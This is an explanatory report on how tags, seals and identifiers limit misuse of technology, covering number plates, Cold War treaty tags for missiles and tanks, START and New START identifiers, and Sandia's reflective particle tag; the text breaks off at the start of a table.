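# Tagging Advanced Technology to Limit Its Destructive Use

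## What a tag can do when someone else holds the object

A tag is a mark, device or measured feature that ties an identity or a permission to one physical object, as a number plate does for a car. Governments and companies use tags, or have proposed them, to limit the harm people can do with nuclear missiles, plastic explosives, drones, exported weapons, satellite terminals and the specialised chips that run artificial intelligence (AI). In each case, the party that fears the harm does not hold the object. A company that has sold a chip cannot lock it away again, and a government cannot store its treaty partner's missiles in its own bunkers. A tag is a way to keep some control over an object that someone else holds.

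The Nuclear Threat Initiative's guide *Chain of Custody, Tags, Seals & Tamper-Indicating Enclosures* defines tags to include any intrinsic characteristic that identifies an item, so the roughness of a patch of metal can be a tag, as can a serial number.

Many ordinary tags are used to track stock, and they work because nobody in the warehouse gains by moving a label to another box. In *Nuclear safeguards and security*, Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2005) distinguish inventory, which means counting and locating things, from security, which must account for an opponent. They tested security devices at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, and they say treaty monitoring reverses the usual security problem because the possible cheat owns the objects and the buildings, has a state's resources, and can keep inspectors out much of the time. A car thief or the buyer of a smuggled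 chip is in a similar position on a smaller scale and can take the tag into a workshop to study it.

### Five functions

A tag can let officials check a limit on objects without counting them all. In *Technologies and Procedures to Verify Warhead Status and Dismantlement*, the physicist Richard Garwin (2001) imagines a census of cars that have no plates. Owners would have to drive them all to a few fields and park them in blocks of ten, and officials would have to establish that no car remained elsewhere. With plates, an official can stop a few cars on any road and check whether each belongs to the permitted total. New York City enforces its limit on taxis this way. Each legal cab has a numbered metal medallion riveted to its hood, and in 1988 Garwin put the market value of the permission to operate one at about $100,000. The medallion turns a limit on cabs into a ban on cabs without medallions,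 and arms controllers took up the same idea for missiles and tanks.

A tag can make something detectable without identifying it. Gas companies add a smell to household gas so that people notice a leak, but nobody can tell from the smell whose gas it is. A tag can also identify one object, or the person responsible for it. A police officer who reads a number plate, for example, can look up the car's registered keeper. Finally, a tag can make an object locatable. Britain's network of more than 18,000 number plate cameras makes around 90 million reads a day, according to *Ghosts on the road* (2025), a report by a group of British parliamentarians, the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Transport Safety. Each read records a registration number, the camera's location and the time.

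A tag's remaining function is to permit or block use of the object. Some car lenders fit a device that stops the engine from starting when the borrower misses payments. A number plate can't do this, so a car still runs without plates or with somebody else's.

Permission is therefore the only one of the five that restrains use directly. Counting, detection, identification and location change what other people know. They prevent harm if somebody acts on that knowledge in time, or if the holder is deterred by expecting that somebody will. How well that works depends on what the holder has to lose from discovery. A driver who wants to avoid a parking charge has something to lose, whereas a car bomber may care only about the next hour. Requiring permission restrains the bomber too, but if the system breaks down, or whoever grants permission refuses it, the rightful holder also loses the use of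 the object.

### From issue to response

In every tagging scheme, someone must issue the tag, bind it to its object, read it later, compare the reading with a record, and act if the tag is missing or wrong. Steve Fetter and Thomas Garwin, in *Tags*, a 1990 chapter on limiting armies in Europe, name three ingredients that cover the early steps: as many tags as there are permitted objects, a mechanism that associates each tag with one object, and a procedure for checking that tags are genuine. Johnston and Garcia (2002), in *Analyzing Vulnerability Results for Tags and Tamper-Indicating Seals*, use the term "use protocol" for everything from buying and storing the tag to training the people who inspect it, and hold that a tag is no better than its protocol. In their experience, attackers defeat tags mostly by fooling people, whereas they defeat locks mostly by beating the hardware.

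British number plates show how much can go wrong at each link. The Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency (DVLA) assigns the numbers, but private suppliers make the plates. The agency has 34,455 registered suppliers, many in private homes or small workshops, and runs no background checks on them, according to *Parliamentary group uncovers widespread number plate illegality, putting national security at risk*, a summary of the parliamentary report by the RAC, a motoring organisation. Some suppliers that handled customers' identity documents had convictions for fraud or violence. The British government accepts that this link needs repair. It said in a parliamentary answer of January 2026, the Department for Transport's *Vehicle Number Plates* (2026), that officials were considering tighter checks on suppliers and ways to make the plates more secure.

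Binding is whatever prevents a tag from being moved to another object unnoticed. A car's license plate is often held on by just a few screws. Reports of stolen plates rose from 3,376 in 2021 to 7,381 in 2025, according to DVLA figures in Direct Line Group's *Sharp rise in stolen and cloned plates* (2026), and the insurer advises drivers to fit tamper-resistant screws. Stronger screws alone are not enough, because it also matters which part carries the tag. Fetter and Thomas Garwin observe that even an unremovable tag would do little good on a tank's fender, since a crew could unbolt the fender and use it to pass one tank after another through a checkpoint. They would put the tag on an essential part, such as the turret. Cars similarly carry a second, more permanent number on the engine block, windshield or frame, though a roadside camera cannot read it.

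Cameras cannot always read a plate that is present. A "ghost plate" has a transparent film over the registration that hides it from cameras, and the parliamentary group found that cellophane, leaves or a marker pen can have the same effect. The group's upper estimate is that one vehicle in fifteen has a modified plate. London's transport authority has more reliable figures, from cameras designed to detect these plates. In 1,000 vehicle checks, it found that 41 per cent of licensed taxis had non-compliant plates, and in later checks on about 800 vehicles the rate was 38 per cent. The RAC interprets the drop as a sign that enforcement worked, but samples of that size could differ by three points by chance.

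A clean reading still has to match a record, and a copied plate can pass that check. Avon and Somerset Police's *Report vehicle cloning* explains that criminals often steal or copy the plates of a car that looks like their own. The camera then reads a genuine number and the register returns a genuine car of about the right appearance, so a single reading does not reveal the crime. Two readings might, if cameras in distant towns recorded the same number within minutes of each other. In practice the innocent owner usually discovers the copy when the fines arrive. In 2024 the DVLA heard from 10,461 people who had received fines or letters about vehicle use they did not recognise, and it issued 136 replacement numbers, as a minister reported in the Department for Transport's *Vehicle Number Plates* (2025). These complaints are not confirmed cases of copying, since some arose when somebody mistyped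 a registration number.

Such mistakes come from the comparison itself. An inspector can miss a false tag or raise a false alarm over a valid one, and a stricter comparison makes misses rarer but false alarms more common. For most uses, Johnston and Garcia judge false alarms to be about as undesirable as misses. Frequent false alarms also help cheaters, because inspectors stop taking alarms seriously.

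The last link is how the authorities respond to a violation. British law allows a fine of up to £1,000 for an incorrectly displayed plate, which may seem cheap to a driver who dodges a charge every working day and rarely meets a police check. In September 2026 the Department for Transport's *Crackdown on illegal number plates with new government funded roads policing team* announced government funding for a national policing centre that will share intelligence on illegal plates and test goggles that reveal plates hidden from cameras. The parliamentary group wants further measures, including penalty points for drivers and the seizure of repeat offenders' vehicles.

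If one part of a tagging system fails, the other parts can't make up for it. If a careless supplier sells a criminal a plate with another driver's number, 18,000 cameras will read it correctly, the register will return a match, and the penalty system will send the fine to that other driver. Better cameras would only speed this up. A plate that nobody could forge would also achieve little if thieves could unscrew it in a car park, or if the police never stopped cars without plates.

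### How tags fail

Counterfeiting means making a false tag that passes as a valid one. Number plates are easy to counterfeit because everything that makes them valid is visible from the street. Fetter and Thomas Garwin would accept a tag that can be copied, provided copying it is prohibitively expensive. How expensive it must be depends on the opponent, since a state that wants extra missiles can spend far more than a motorist who wants to avoid parking charges.

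Transfer means moving a valid tag from a permitted object to a forbidden one. A thief who moves the plates from a parked car to a getaway car has forged nothing, so even the best anti-counterfeiting features wouldn't stop him. Los Alamos researchers call this "lifting" a tag, and Fetter and Garwin call it swapping. The defence is to attach the tag so that, if it comes off, it plainly shows that it was removed.

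An attacker can instead spoof the reader, making it register a valid tag that isn't there or a false location. A forger who hacked a camera's data link and inserted a reading, for example, would not need a plate. In Fetter and Thomas Garwin's example, an attacker reroutes an electronic reader's signals to a valid tag somewhere else, so the reader gets a genuine reply from the wrong place. An inspector touching the tag can rule this out fairly easily, but remote reading needs special precautions.

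A cruder method is to remove the tag, destroy it or, as with a ghost plate, hide it from the device that reads it. Whether this works depends on how suspicious a missing tag is. A car without plates stands out because the law requires every car on the road to have them. A missing tag proves very little when many lawful objects have none, for example because their makers sold them before the scheme began.

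An untagged substitute is an object that does the same harm but never carried a tag, because its owner hid it, built it at home or bought it from someone outside the scheme. For example, robbers can escape on an off-road motorcycle that was never registered. Richard Garwin treats this as a major concern for nuclear warheads, since even a small country has enough mines and basements to hide a hundred of them. Improving the tag does not reduce this problem. Fetter and Thomas Garwin argue that tags can at most stop the owner from mixing hidden weapons with tagged ones, so that the owner needs a separate and expensive system for storing, repairing and training with the hidden ones. That argument is weaker for objects that work without such support.

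### Seals, locks and custody

A seal is a device that shows whether someone has opened or removed something. Johnston (2006), in *Tamper-Indicating Seals*, contrasts it with a lock, which delays an intruder, and a burglar alarm, which reports the intrusion at once so that guards can come. A seal only leaves evidence for a later inspection. The ancient Egyptians covered the door edges of tombs with mud and plaster, which a robber could easily break but could not restore, so archaeologists could see thousands of years later which tombs had been looted. Johnston objects to the phrase "tamper-proof seal" because a seal that resisted all tampering would keep no record of it.

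A security tag has to reveal that someone has moved it, as a seal would, and a seal needs its own number or pattern, as a tag has, or an intruder could replace it with a duplicate. Tags and seals share a weakness because both rely on the person who inspects them. Johnston's group asked 72 tamper-detection experts at a conference to pick out the food and drug packages that an undergraduate had opened and closed again with everyday tools, and the experts did no better than random guessing.

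Physical custody differs from all of these because a custodian holds the object, guards it and can refuse to hand it over. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not turn civil nuclear material into weapons, is not a custodian. Maerli and Johnston (2002) stress in *Safeguarding This and Verifying That* that the agency has neither the legal authority nor the means to stop a state from taking the material, and that its job is to look for evidence and raise the alarm. IAEA inspectors verified about 27,900 seals in 2021, by the agency's own count. These seals protect the material only through what governments do when they learn that one is broken.

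### Keys and signed messages

Electronic tags replace the visible number with a secret cryptographic key, a long number that a person or device uses to scramble or sign data. Keys for signing come in pairs. *Private key/private signature key*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, specifies that the owner keeps the private key secret. Anyone may have the matching public key.

A signed message carries an extra number that the sender computes from the message and the sender's private key. Anyone with the public key can check that number, and a match shows that the message came from the holder of the private key and that nobody has altered it since. A signature does not hide the message's contents, and NIST's definition of *digital signature* includes this limit.

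A signing tag is much harder to counterfeit than a number plate, which can be copied from a photograph, because the forger must extract the tag's private key. If the reader sends a new random number each time and accepts only a signature on that number, a recording of an old reply will not pass either. But the signature proves only that the key was used, not that the key is still inside the right object or that the reply came from nearby. Physics Today's *Challenges in national nuclear security need specific viable solutions* says that encryption does not really solve the problems of the radio tags businesses use to track goods, since a cheat can still move a tag from one container to another. Cryptography strengthens the reading and comparing of a tag, but keeping the tag bound to its object still depends on glue, bolts and circuit design.

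### Which case illustrates which function

At the end of the Cold War, researchers proposed treaty tags for counting missiles and tanks. Two tags built for nuclear weapons were meant to identify a weapon as the same one as before. Chemical markers make plastic explosives easier to detect, and some drones broadcast their identity and location. Timing an AI chip's replies to trusted computers is meant to show where the chip is. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, raises the question of who would respond if a chip were in the wrong country. Other mechanisms control permission to use an object. Suppliers can remotely disable some exported weapons and Starlink satellite terminals, and some designs for AI chips would make them stop working unless someone renewed their licence.

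## Treaty tags for counting missiles and tanks

A ban on a weapon is easier to check than a limit on its numbers. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their intermediate-range land-based missiles. Richard Garwin pointed out a year later that seeing even one such missile after the three-year deadline would reveal a violation. By then the two countries were negotiating the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which would halve their long-range nuclear weapons. Seeing one missile would not reveal a violation of that treaty, because half the weapons would remain in service.

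Earlier treaties had limited silos, bombers and missile submarines, which satellites could count. By the late 1980s both sides were relying more on mobile missiles, carried by truck or train, which are hard for an attacker to find and destroy but also hard for inspectors to count. In 1989 Fetter and Garwin, in *Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements*, proposed a way to give a limit most of the advantages of a ban. The parties would make one tag for each weapon the treaty allowed and attach it to that weapon. Any weapon without a tag would be illegal, like a New York cab without a medallion, and a single sighting by an inspector, a satellite or a citizen of the cheating country would prove the violation.

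Suppose inspectors without tags find 30 missiles at one site in January, 40 at another in June and 50 at a third in December. The country may own 120 missiles, or it may own 50 and move them around. If the treaty allows 100, the inspectors cannot tell whether the country complies. They could visit every site on the same day, but that would take many inspectors and would show a potential attacker where all the missiles were. A declared list of how many missiles each site holds would help, although inspectors visiting a site could still not be sure they had seen every missile there. With tags, they can check for violations without knowing the total, because they only have to check that each missile they find is tagged.

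### Nine requirements

Fetter and Garwin set nine requirements for a treaty tag. The owner of the weapons must be unable to copy a tag, spoof the tag reader, or move a tag to another weapon without the inspectors finding out. The tag must not help the other side locate the weapon to attack it, or collect information beyond what the treaty requires. It must also leave the weapon's performance unharmed, survive heat, damp, vibration and some abuse, cost little, and rarely cause a false alarm.

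Some of these requirements conflict. To make copying harder, Fetter and Garwin would build in features that the inspecting side never discloses, such as an unusual mix of isotopes in one small part. Inspectors would occasionally take back a few tags and test them in a laboratory, so a counterfeiter could never know whether he had copied everything. But the owner of a nuclear missile will not accept a foreign device on it without knowing what the device contains. The proposed compromise is to deliver twice as many tags as the treaty requires and let the owner pick half at random to take apart and return. This would expose a hidden transmitter, camera or explosive charge but would probably miss a subtle chemical signature.

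The ban on homing signals rules out the simplest tag, a radio beacon. Satellites could easily count missiles that carried beacons, but warheads could also steer towards them. Letting the owner switch the beacons off in a crisis might make it worse, because the other side could take the silence as preparation for war and would have a reason to attack at once, while it still knew roughly where the missiles were. Fetter and Garwin preferred beacons that transmit briefly and at random, about once every ten days. If the missiles moved every day, the other side would know the current position of only a tenth of them.

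An owner who planned to cheat could also set off false alarms on purpose, then move illegal weapons once inspectors stopped paying attention.

Fetter and Garwin would accept tags that cost up to a few per cent of the weapon's price. The following year they applied the idea to the talks on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which covered more than 140,000 tanks, artillery pieces, armoured vehicles, aircraft and helicopters in 21 countries. They estimated that even at $15,000 each, then about the price of a new car, the tags would cost $2 billion in total, when the countries concerned were spending hundreds of billions a year on their forces. The estimate excludes the cost of the people who would read the tags.

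### Where to attach the tag

A tank's turret is a better place for a tag than its fender because the turret is hard to remove or hide and makes up much of the tank's value. Limiting turrets therefore comes close to limiting tanks. For the same reasons, Fetter and Garwin chose the barrel of an artillery piece, the engine block of an armoured personnel carrier and the engine of a combat jet. They had no good answer for helicopters, which have no such large external part, but suggested a simple tag on the engine housing and an occasional close inspection of the engine inside.

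Missiles are difficult to tag directly because anything stuck to the outside may disturb the airflow in flight, and most mobile missiles are stored in and launched from a canister. A tag on the canister identifies only the canister. The owner could replace the permitted missile with an undeclared one and send that one to an official depot for repair under a valid tag. To prevent this, the parties could agree to open canisters only at depots where inspectors watch the gate, and keep them sealed everywhere else. Richard Garwin suggested wrapping the canister in a mesh of a single optical fibre. Technicians could reach small components through the mesh, but they could not remove the missile without cutting the fibre and interrupting the light inside it.

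### Reading tags on site, remotely and at choke points

Inspectors on site can walk up to a tag and read it. An electronic tag could also respond to an infrared signal from a few tens of metres away, much as a television responds to a remote control. Tags that depend on a complicated surface pattern take longer to check, so at a site with 100 guns, Fetter and Garwin would have inspectors look at the painted number on every gun and examine the pattern on only a few.

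Remote reading would spare the owner most of these visits. A tag could use a navigation receiver to record which map square the weapon was in, then release the record some days later. The inspecting side would compare the records with its satellite photographs. A photographed missile that matched no tag's record would be illegal. The method depends on a satellite happening to photograph an untagged missile, which Fetter and Garwin considered unlikely because a cheater would keep it carefully hidden. A faulty record would also look exactly like a violation.

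Richard Garwin envisioned a more active version, in which Soviet crews would have about two hours to bring a relay box to a missile that American intelligence had spotted. The Americans would then query the tag by satellite, and the timing of the reply would show where the relay was and that the tag was beside it.

A choke point is a place that weapons have to pass, such as a junction in the railway network used by missile trains. Scales or X-ray machines there would pick out any load that could be a missile, and an electronic reader would check it for a tag. If it had none, the owner would have to let inspectors look inside. Readers at the ends of runways could check combat aircraft for tags. Where there is no natural choke point, the parties can create one by putting a monitored fence with a gate around a factory or repair depot. Fencing the areas where missiles are deployed would be far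 more expensive. For ten areas of 100 missiles each, Fetter and Garwin estimated a perimeter of at least 2,000 kilometres, at perhaps a million dollars per kilometre. With tags, the parties could fence only the factories and depots and leave the deployment areas open.

### The odds of finding a violation

Fetter and Garwin give an example of how few visits a tagging system might need. A country has illegally placed 100 untagged missiles in a deployment area. On each visit inspectors search 1 per cent of the area, and they have a 20 per cent chance of finding any particular missile in the part they search. The chance that one visit finds one given missile is therefore 0.01 × 0.2, or 0.002, and the chance that the visit misses it is 0.998. To escape altogether, all 100 missiles must escape on every visit. With four visits a year for two years, that makes 800 separate escapes, so the probability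 of detection is

1 − 0.998^800 ≈ 0.80.

The number of legal missiles does not appear in the formula, so inspectors have the same chance of success whether the treaty allows 200 missiles or 2,000, provided they can check the tag on each one they find.

But the chance of detection depends heavily on the number of illegal missiles. With 20 untagged missiles instead of 100, there are only 160 escape probabilities to multiply, and the chance of detection falls to 1 − 0.998^160, or about 27 per cent. The same formula gives the other values below.

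| Untagged missiles | Chance of detection per visit | Chance after eight visits | Time to reach about 80%, at four visits a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18% | 80% | 2 years |
| 50 | 10% | 55% | 4 years |
| 20 | 4% | 27% | 10 years |
| 10 | 2% | 15% | 20 years |

Fetter and Garwin were not very worried about small violations, since a hidden force changes the military balance only if it is a sizeable fraction of the permitted one. That is reasonable for a treaty that allows a thousand missiles. If a later treaty allowed only 50, 20 hidden missiles would be a large advantage, and inspectors would probably need years to find them.

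The calculation also assumes that the chance of finding one missile does not depend on whether the inspectors find another, and that each visit is independent of the rest. A cheater can break the first assumption by parking all 100 missiles together in one hundredth of the area. The inspectors will almost certainly find some of them if they search that part, but they have only a 1 per cent chance of choosing it on each visit. Over eight visits, the probability of detection drops from 80 per cent to about 8 per cent. It drops further if the cheater learns where the inspectors are going in time to drive the missiles away.

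Richard Garwin approached the sampling problem by counting weapons instead of areas. If a fraction F of all the weapons is illegal, and the inspectors want a probability C of finding at least one, they must check

S = log(1 − C) / log(1 − F)

weapons at random. For a 90 per cent chance of exposing a force that is one-tenth illegal, they need to check about 22 weapons. If only one weapon in a hundred is illegal, they need about 230. His formula requires that legal and illegal weapons be equally easy for the inspectors to reach.

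These calculations assume that an illegal weapon has no tag or an obviously false one. In their 1990 chapter, Fetter and Garwin worked out what happens if the owner can copy tags. In their example, a country is allowed 20,000 tanks, 400 at each of 50 sites, and secretly adds 10 per cent more with duplicate numbers painted on them. Each week inspectors choose two sites and check a tenth of the tanks there. They detect the fraud only if they see two tanks with the same number, which has about a 1.4 per cent chance of happening each week and a roughly even chance over a year. If nobody can copy the tags, any extra tank is evidence by itself, and checking 40 tanks at a single site exposes the fraud with a probability of 98 per cent. The example makes a strong case for tags that are hard to forge, but it assumes that the country spreads its illegal tanks evenly among the legal ones, at the sites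 that inspectors visit.

### Hidden weapons, refused visits and vague definitions

A careful cheat would keep untagged weapons away from the declared sites. If inspectors never enter the mine or warehouse where the weapons are hidden, the probability of detection is zero, however many times they visit the declared sites. Fetter and Garwin accept this and say that tagging is useful only as an addition to satellites and other forms of inspection.

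A cheat can also refuse the visit. A government with an untagged missile on a base will find a reason to delay the inspectors or turn them away, because any excuse is better than being caught. Fetter and Garwin see "a paradox of sorts" here, since once a treaty makes a missing tag the proof of cheating, other countries may come to accept no other proof, and the cheat can keep inspectors from seeing it. The inspecting side would then have to act on weaker evidence, such as a refused visit, a damaged tag or missiles slipping out of a declared site. Fetter and Garwin answer that tags would at least have forced the cheat into this suspicious behaviour. That is true, but a refusal can also have innocent explanations, since armies keep secrets unrelated to the treaty, and governments that would prefer to avoid a confrontation can choose to believe them.

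Tags cannot make up for a vague definition of what a treaty limits, either. Fetter and Garwin imagined a limit on troops in central Europe, with an identity card for each permitted soldier. The card would accept a thumbprint only within two or three days of issue, so that commanders could not hold cards back and hand them out just before an inspection. But an inspector who met an armed man in uniform without a card might still be told that he was a policeman or a customs officer. For periods of tension, they proposed marking soldiers' foreheads with ink that would not wash off for a while. Tanks are easier to define because they have no civilian use, whereas an army lorry looks much like any other lorry.

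The main reply to the problem of hidden stockpiles is that they need a separate support system, which is hard to build and keep secret. If inspectors read tags at the gates of every known factory, test range and repair depot, an untagged missile cannot use any of them. The owner has to build secret replacements for these sites and staff them with people who know that their country is breaking a treaty. One of them may talk, or a train carrying an undeclared missile may crash. If satellites would detect a test flight, the owner may never learn whether the hidden missiles work.

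This reply is much stronger for missiles than for tanks. An illegal tank can stand in a warehouse until shortly before a war while its crew trains openly on a legal tank of the same type. A country that cheats on a limit on conventional weapons therefore has to hide only the storage and some maintenance. Under a complete ban, the crew would have no legal tank to train on. Fetter and Garwin called this difference "possibly decisive" in 1989 and "decisive" in 1990.

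### What START adopted

American officials took tagging seriously enough to pay for working devices. *Tagging RDT&E* (Hill, Dreasei and McCann, 1994) records that in 1989 the US government showed the Soviet delegation at the START talks a tag made of reflective particles in clear plastic. No START tag was yet ready for production, so the Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency hired the engineering firm BDM to help develop and test them. The contract began at $3.9 million, and its ceiling later rose to $11 million. BDM examined nine designs from government laboratories, including fibre-optic seals, microchips and a method that identified a missile casing by its ultrasonic echoes. It also built ten prototype systems for reading the particle tag. BDM considered them fit for field use after minor changes, but the agency put them in its archive.

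The treaty that the two countries signed in 1991 used numbers instead. The U.S. State Department's *Annex 6 Procedures Relating to Unique Identifiers* defines a "unique identifier" as a non-repeating production number that the inspected country applies with its own technology. The rule covered only intercontinental missiles for mobile launchers. For existing missiles carried in canisters, the number went on the canister. For new ones, the owner had to number both the canister and the missile's first stage, and declare which belonged together. This partly closed the loophole of swapping the missile inside a canister, but inspectors could read the stage's number only if it was visible without opening the canister or if the crew took the missile out to destroy it. The owner's escort chose the spot from which inspectors read the number.

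Such a number fails the first of the nine requirements for a tag, because a country that paints its own numbers can paint the same one twice. Other parts of START partly made up for this weakness. Each side gave the other the numbers of its mobile missiles, so any number not on the list would be suspicious. American monitors were also stationed permanently at the gate of the Soviet mobile missile factory in Votkinsk, and Soviet monitors at a plant in Magna, Utah. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American think tank, counts these arrangements among the treaty's main strengths. The owner had to tell the monitors a new missile's number before it left through the gate, and any extra missile from Votkinsk would have had to pass the American monitors.

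### Serial numbers for Europe and New START

In Europe the tagging plan met resistance earlier. By August 1991 BDM had concluded that diplomats were unlikely to agree on tags in the next round of talks, and that tagging a large share of the equipment in active units was impractical. It recommended the narrower step of using serial numbers to follow tanks and guns through destruction or conversion, and tags to follow combat aircraft and attack helicopters through the same process. Fetter and Garwin wanted to show that the weapons still in service were legal, whereas BDM proposed to show that the weapons a country claimed to have scrapped were gone.

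Fetter and Garwin themselves warned that tags were "a gimmick" that would help only if verification problems were holding up a treaty. Otherwise, tags might give negotiators a technical subject to argue about endlessly while the real disagreements continued.

New START, the 2010 successor treaty, used identifiers more widely. Under its *Annex on Inspection Activities*, every intercontinental missile, submarine-launched missile and heavy bomber had to carry a number that its owner applied and could never change. The owner repeated a deployed missile's number on or beside its launcher, where inspectors could see it. But the treaty did not keep the permanent monitoring of mobile missile production. The Heritage Foundation's *New START*, an assessment by a conservative American think tank, describes this as one of the most significant losses and questions whether the treaty could expose a covert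 force. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* defends the arrangement on the grounds that inspectors could still follow mobile missiles by their numbers and had only 35 Russian sites to cover, compared with about 70 in the former Soviet Union under START.

The two assessments concern different kinds of cheating. With fewer sites, inspectors are more likely to catch a missile with the wrong number at a declared base. But they learn little about a missile that left the factory without a declared number and never went to one of those bases. Checks at the factory gate were useful for catching that kind of missile.

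### Lists that stay secret

Neither START nor New START put identifiers on warheads. Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, explain that the treaties counted warheads through the missiles and bombers that carried them. The treaties did not limit shorter-range nuclear weapons. Attaching tags to warheads is harder because their owners worry about safety and about inspectors learning too much. So DeLand, Glaser and colleagues (2017), in *Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions*, studied a tag that stays near the weapon without touching it.

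Countries could also exchange information about every warhead in a form that the other side cannot yet read. Richard Garwin proposed that each country list its warheads with their tag numbers and locations, keep the list, and hand over only a "hash" of each line. A hash is a short number computed from a text so that nobody can find a different text with the same result. Inspectors would later pick a hash at random. The owner would reveal the matching line and keep the warhead in place until the inspectors arrived. They would check that the line produced the hash they already held and that the warhead was at the listed location. The owner could not rewrite the list after learning which line the inspectors had picked. Each line would have to include something unguessable, or the other side could compute hashes for every plausible location until one matched.

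Perry and Zhukov extend this into a "warhead passport", a chain of such sealed records to which the owner adds a new one whenever a warhead moves or changes status. Each new record comes with a mathematical proof that the change obeyed the treaty's rules, without disclosing what changed. Their group demonstrated a prototype to the US State Department in 2023.

The proof covers only the records. A warhead that its owner never entered has no passport, so the proof cannot reveal it. Perry and Zhukov reply that both countries already keep accurate inventories for their own safety, and that a false second set would be risky to maintain because spies or satellites might notice the discrepancies. This resembles Fetter and Garwin's argument about the cost of a parallel system, but keeping false records costs much less than running a secret missile factory.

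### Nuclear inspections in 2026

New START allowed each country up to 18 inspections a year (Outlook India, *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together*, 2026). The COVID-19 pandemic halted inspections in 2020, and they never resumed. In February 2023, President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, saying Russia could not admit American inspectors while Washington and its allies openly sought its defeat in Ukraine (Los Angeles Times, *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends*, 2026). Russia also stopped the required data exchanges (Fox News, *No limits, no inspections*, 2026), though both countries said they still respected the treaty's numerical limits.

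This was the kind of refusal Fetter and Garwin had described, with an openly stated political reason. It breached Russia's duty to admit inspectors but did not show whether Russia had more missiles than the treaty allowed. American inspectors could not read the identifying numbers on the missiles, even if the numbers were still there.

The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and no binding limit on the two largest nuclear arsenals has replaced it. On 19 November the presidents of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), published in December, the United States had still not begun negotiations with either country.

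## Two tags built for nuclear weapons

Under START, owners applied the identifying numbers to their own missiles, and neither START nor New START put any identifier on a warhead. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, designed a tag for each situation. Their reflective particle tag was meant for missiles and is much harder to copy or move than a painted number. Their Buddy Tag stands beside the warhead, so it suits owners who will not let anyone attach a device to the weapon.

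### A pattern that nobody designed

A reflective particle tag is a patch of clear plastic filled with small reflective grains. Technicians crush micaceous hematite, a shiny iron ore, into irregular grains with flat faces and stir them into a liquid resin. They apply the mixture to a marked area of the missile and harden it under an ultraviolet lamp. Each grain sets in a random position and at a random angle.

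To read the tag, an inspector photographs it several times, lighting it from a different direction each time. Only grains tilted at the right angle reflect the light into the camera, so each picture shows a different pattern of bright points on a dark background. The inspector compares these pictures with a set taken when the tag was new.

In *Reflective Particle Technology for Identification of Critical Components*, the Sandia engineer Keith Tolk explains the choice with four principles from Don Bauder, who began the work. Anyone with the same technology can duplicate a designed pattern, and counterfeiters in Hong Kong had recently duplicated the holograms on credit cards. A forger can copy any surface feature in at least as much detail as an inspector could check in the field. A forger can also copy any flat pattern, however complicated. The hardest pattern to copy is a random one in several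 dimensions.

Holograms are vulnerable because their maker has a process for producing thousands of identical ones, and a forger can build the same process. No such process exists for the particle tag, and even Sandia could not make the same one twice. A photograph of the tag would not fool an inspector either, because the bright spots in a flat print stay the same when the light moves. Gonzales, Wang and colleagues (2009), in *Reflective Particle Tag for Arms Control and Safeguards Authentication*, found that moving the light by 90 degrees changed the picture as much as substituting a different tag. A forger therefore has to position and tilt thousands of grains correctly, so that a single patch produces several unrelated patterns as the light moves. Tolk wrote that nobody had demonstrated a practical way to do this, although for some systems an opponent might spend several million dollars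 per tag.

The resin also glues the tag to the missile, which protects against transfer. Tolk wanted it to grip so firmly that trying to peel it off would break it into small pieces and destroy the pattern. In pull tests, Hill and colleagues found that tags tended to break up well before they came away.

The grains weaken the glue, however. Merkle, Horak and colleagues (2010), in *Automated Reflective Particle Tag System for Physical Authentication*, tested mixtures with different amounts of hematite. The original recipe, 72 per cent hematite by weight, had the lowest pull strength, though also the most consistent at room temperature. They also tried an epoxy resin, which usually broke inside the tag and left part of it stuck to the surface. In one set of tests on painted steel, the paint gave way first, so a tag on a painted missile is held no more securely than the paint.

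### Comparing two star fields

Tolk found that experienced inspectors could reliably match two prints by eye but could not always tell whether one "constellation" had shifted slightly, as it might in a careful forgery. The reader that BDM tested for the Defense Nuclear Agency therefore took 20 pictures under 20 lights, and a computer made the comparison.

The computer kept only the brightest 1 per cent of the points in each picture, to remove the background. It then lined up the new picture with the reference and compared the brightness at each point. If a₁, a₂ and so on are the brightness values in the reference picture, and b₁, b₂ and so on are those in the new one, the score is

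100 × Σaᵢbᵢ / √(Σaᵢ² × Σbᵢ²).

Suppose the reference picture has only three points, with brightness 200, 0 and 100. A new reading of 100, 0 and 50 scores 100, because the pattern is the same and only the lamp is weaker. A reading of 0, 150 and 0 scores zero, because its only bright point is dark in the reference.

The inspector accepts the tag if the median of its 20 scores reaches a threshold. BDM calculated that a threshold of 20.6 would reject a valid tag once in a million readings and accept a wrong one with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻²². Raising the threshold to 41.2 would make a wrong acceptance even less likely but would reject one valid tag in a thousand.

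No experiment could confirm a probability as small as 10⁻²². BDM obtained it by fitting curves to a limited number of readings and extending them far beyond the data. The figure is also only the chance that one ordinary tag happens to resemble another. It is of little use for judging whether a government could deliberately build a tag to resemble a particular one, which is what a treaty inspector would worry about.

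### Tests in sunlight, cold and salt fog

In November 1990, field personnel made particle tags on samples of weapon materials at BDM's site in Albuquerque. They read the tags on a workbench and then on mock-up weapons in sunlight, indoor light, darkness and extreme cold. They found the equipment easy to use. BDM estimated the chance of accepting a wrong tag at two in a hundred million, but false alarms were a bigger problem, especially in the cold. Scores also tended to drop when the inspector used a different reader from the one that had taken the reference pictures, as inspectors would often have to do under a treaty lasting many years.

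At about −29°C, the portable batteries ran out before the tag reader had warmed up, so BDM recommended that the inspected country supply the electricity instead.

Other tests exposed the tags to heat, humidity, fungus, salt fog, vibration and shock. Tags on the composite materials used in missile casings had no significant problems. On aluminium and steel, corrosion around the tag lowered the scores by more than 15 points in the salt fog and fungus tests, and BDM recommended a protective cover. The Pentagon ordered development of the particle tag to end in April 1991, about three months before the two countries signed START.

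The agency's programme also covered other ways of identifying a weapon or the seal around it. The table gives the main ones.

| Design | Source of the identity | Result |
|---|---|---|
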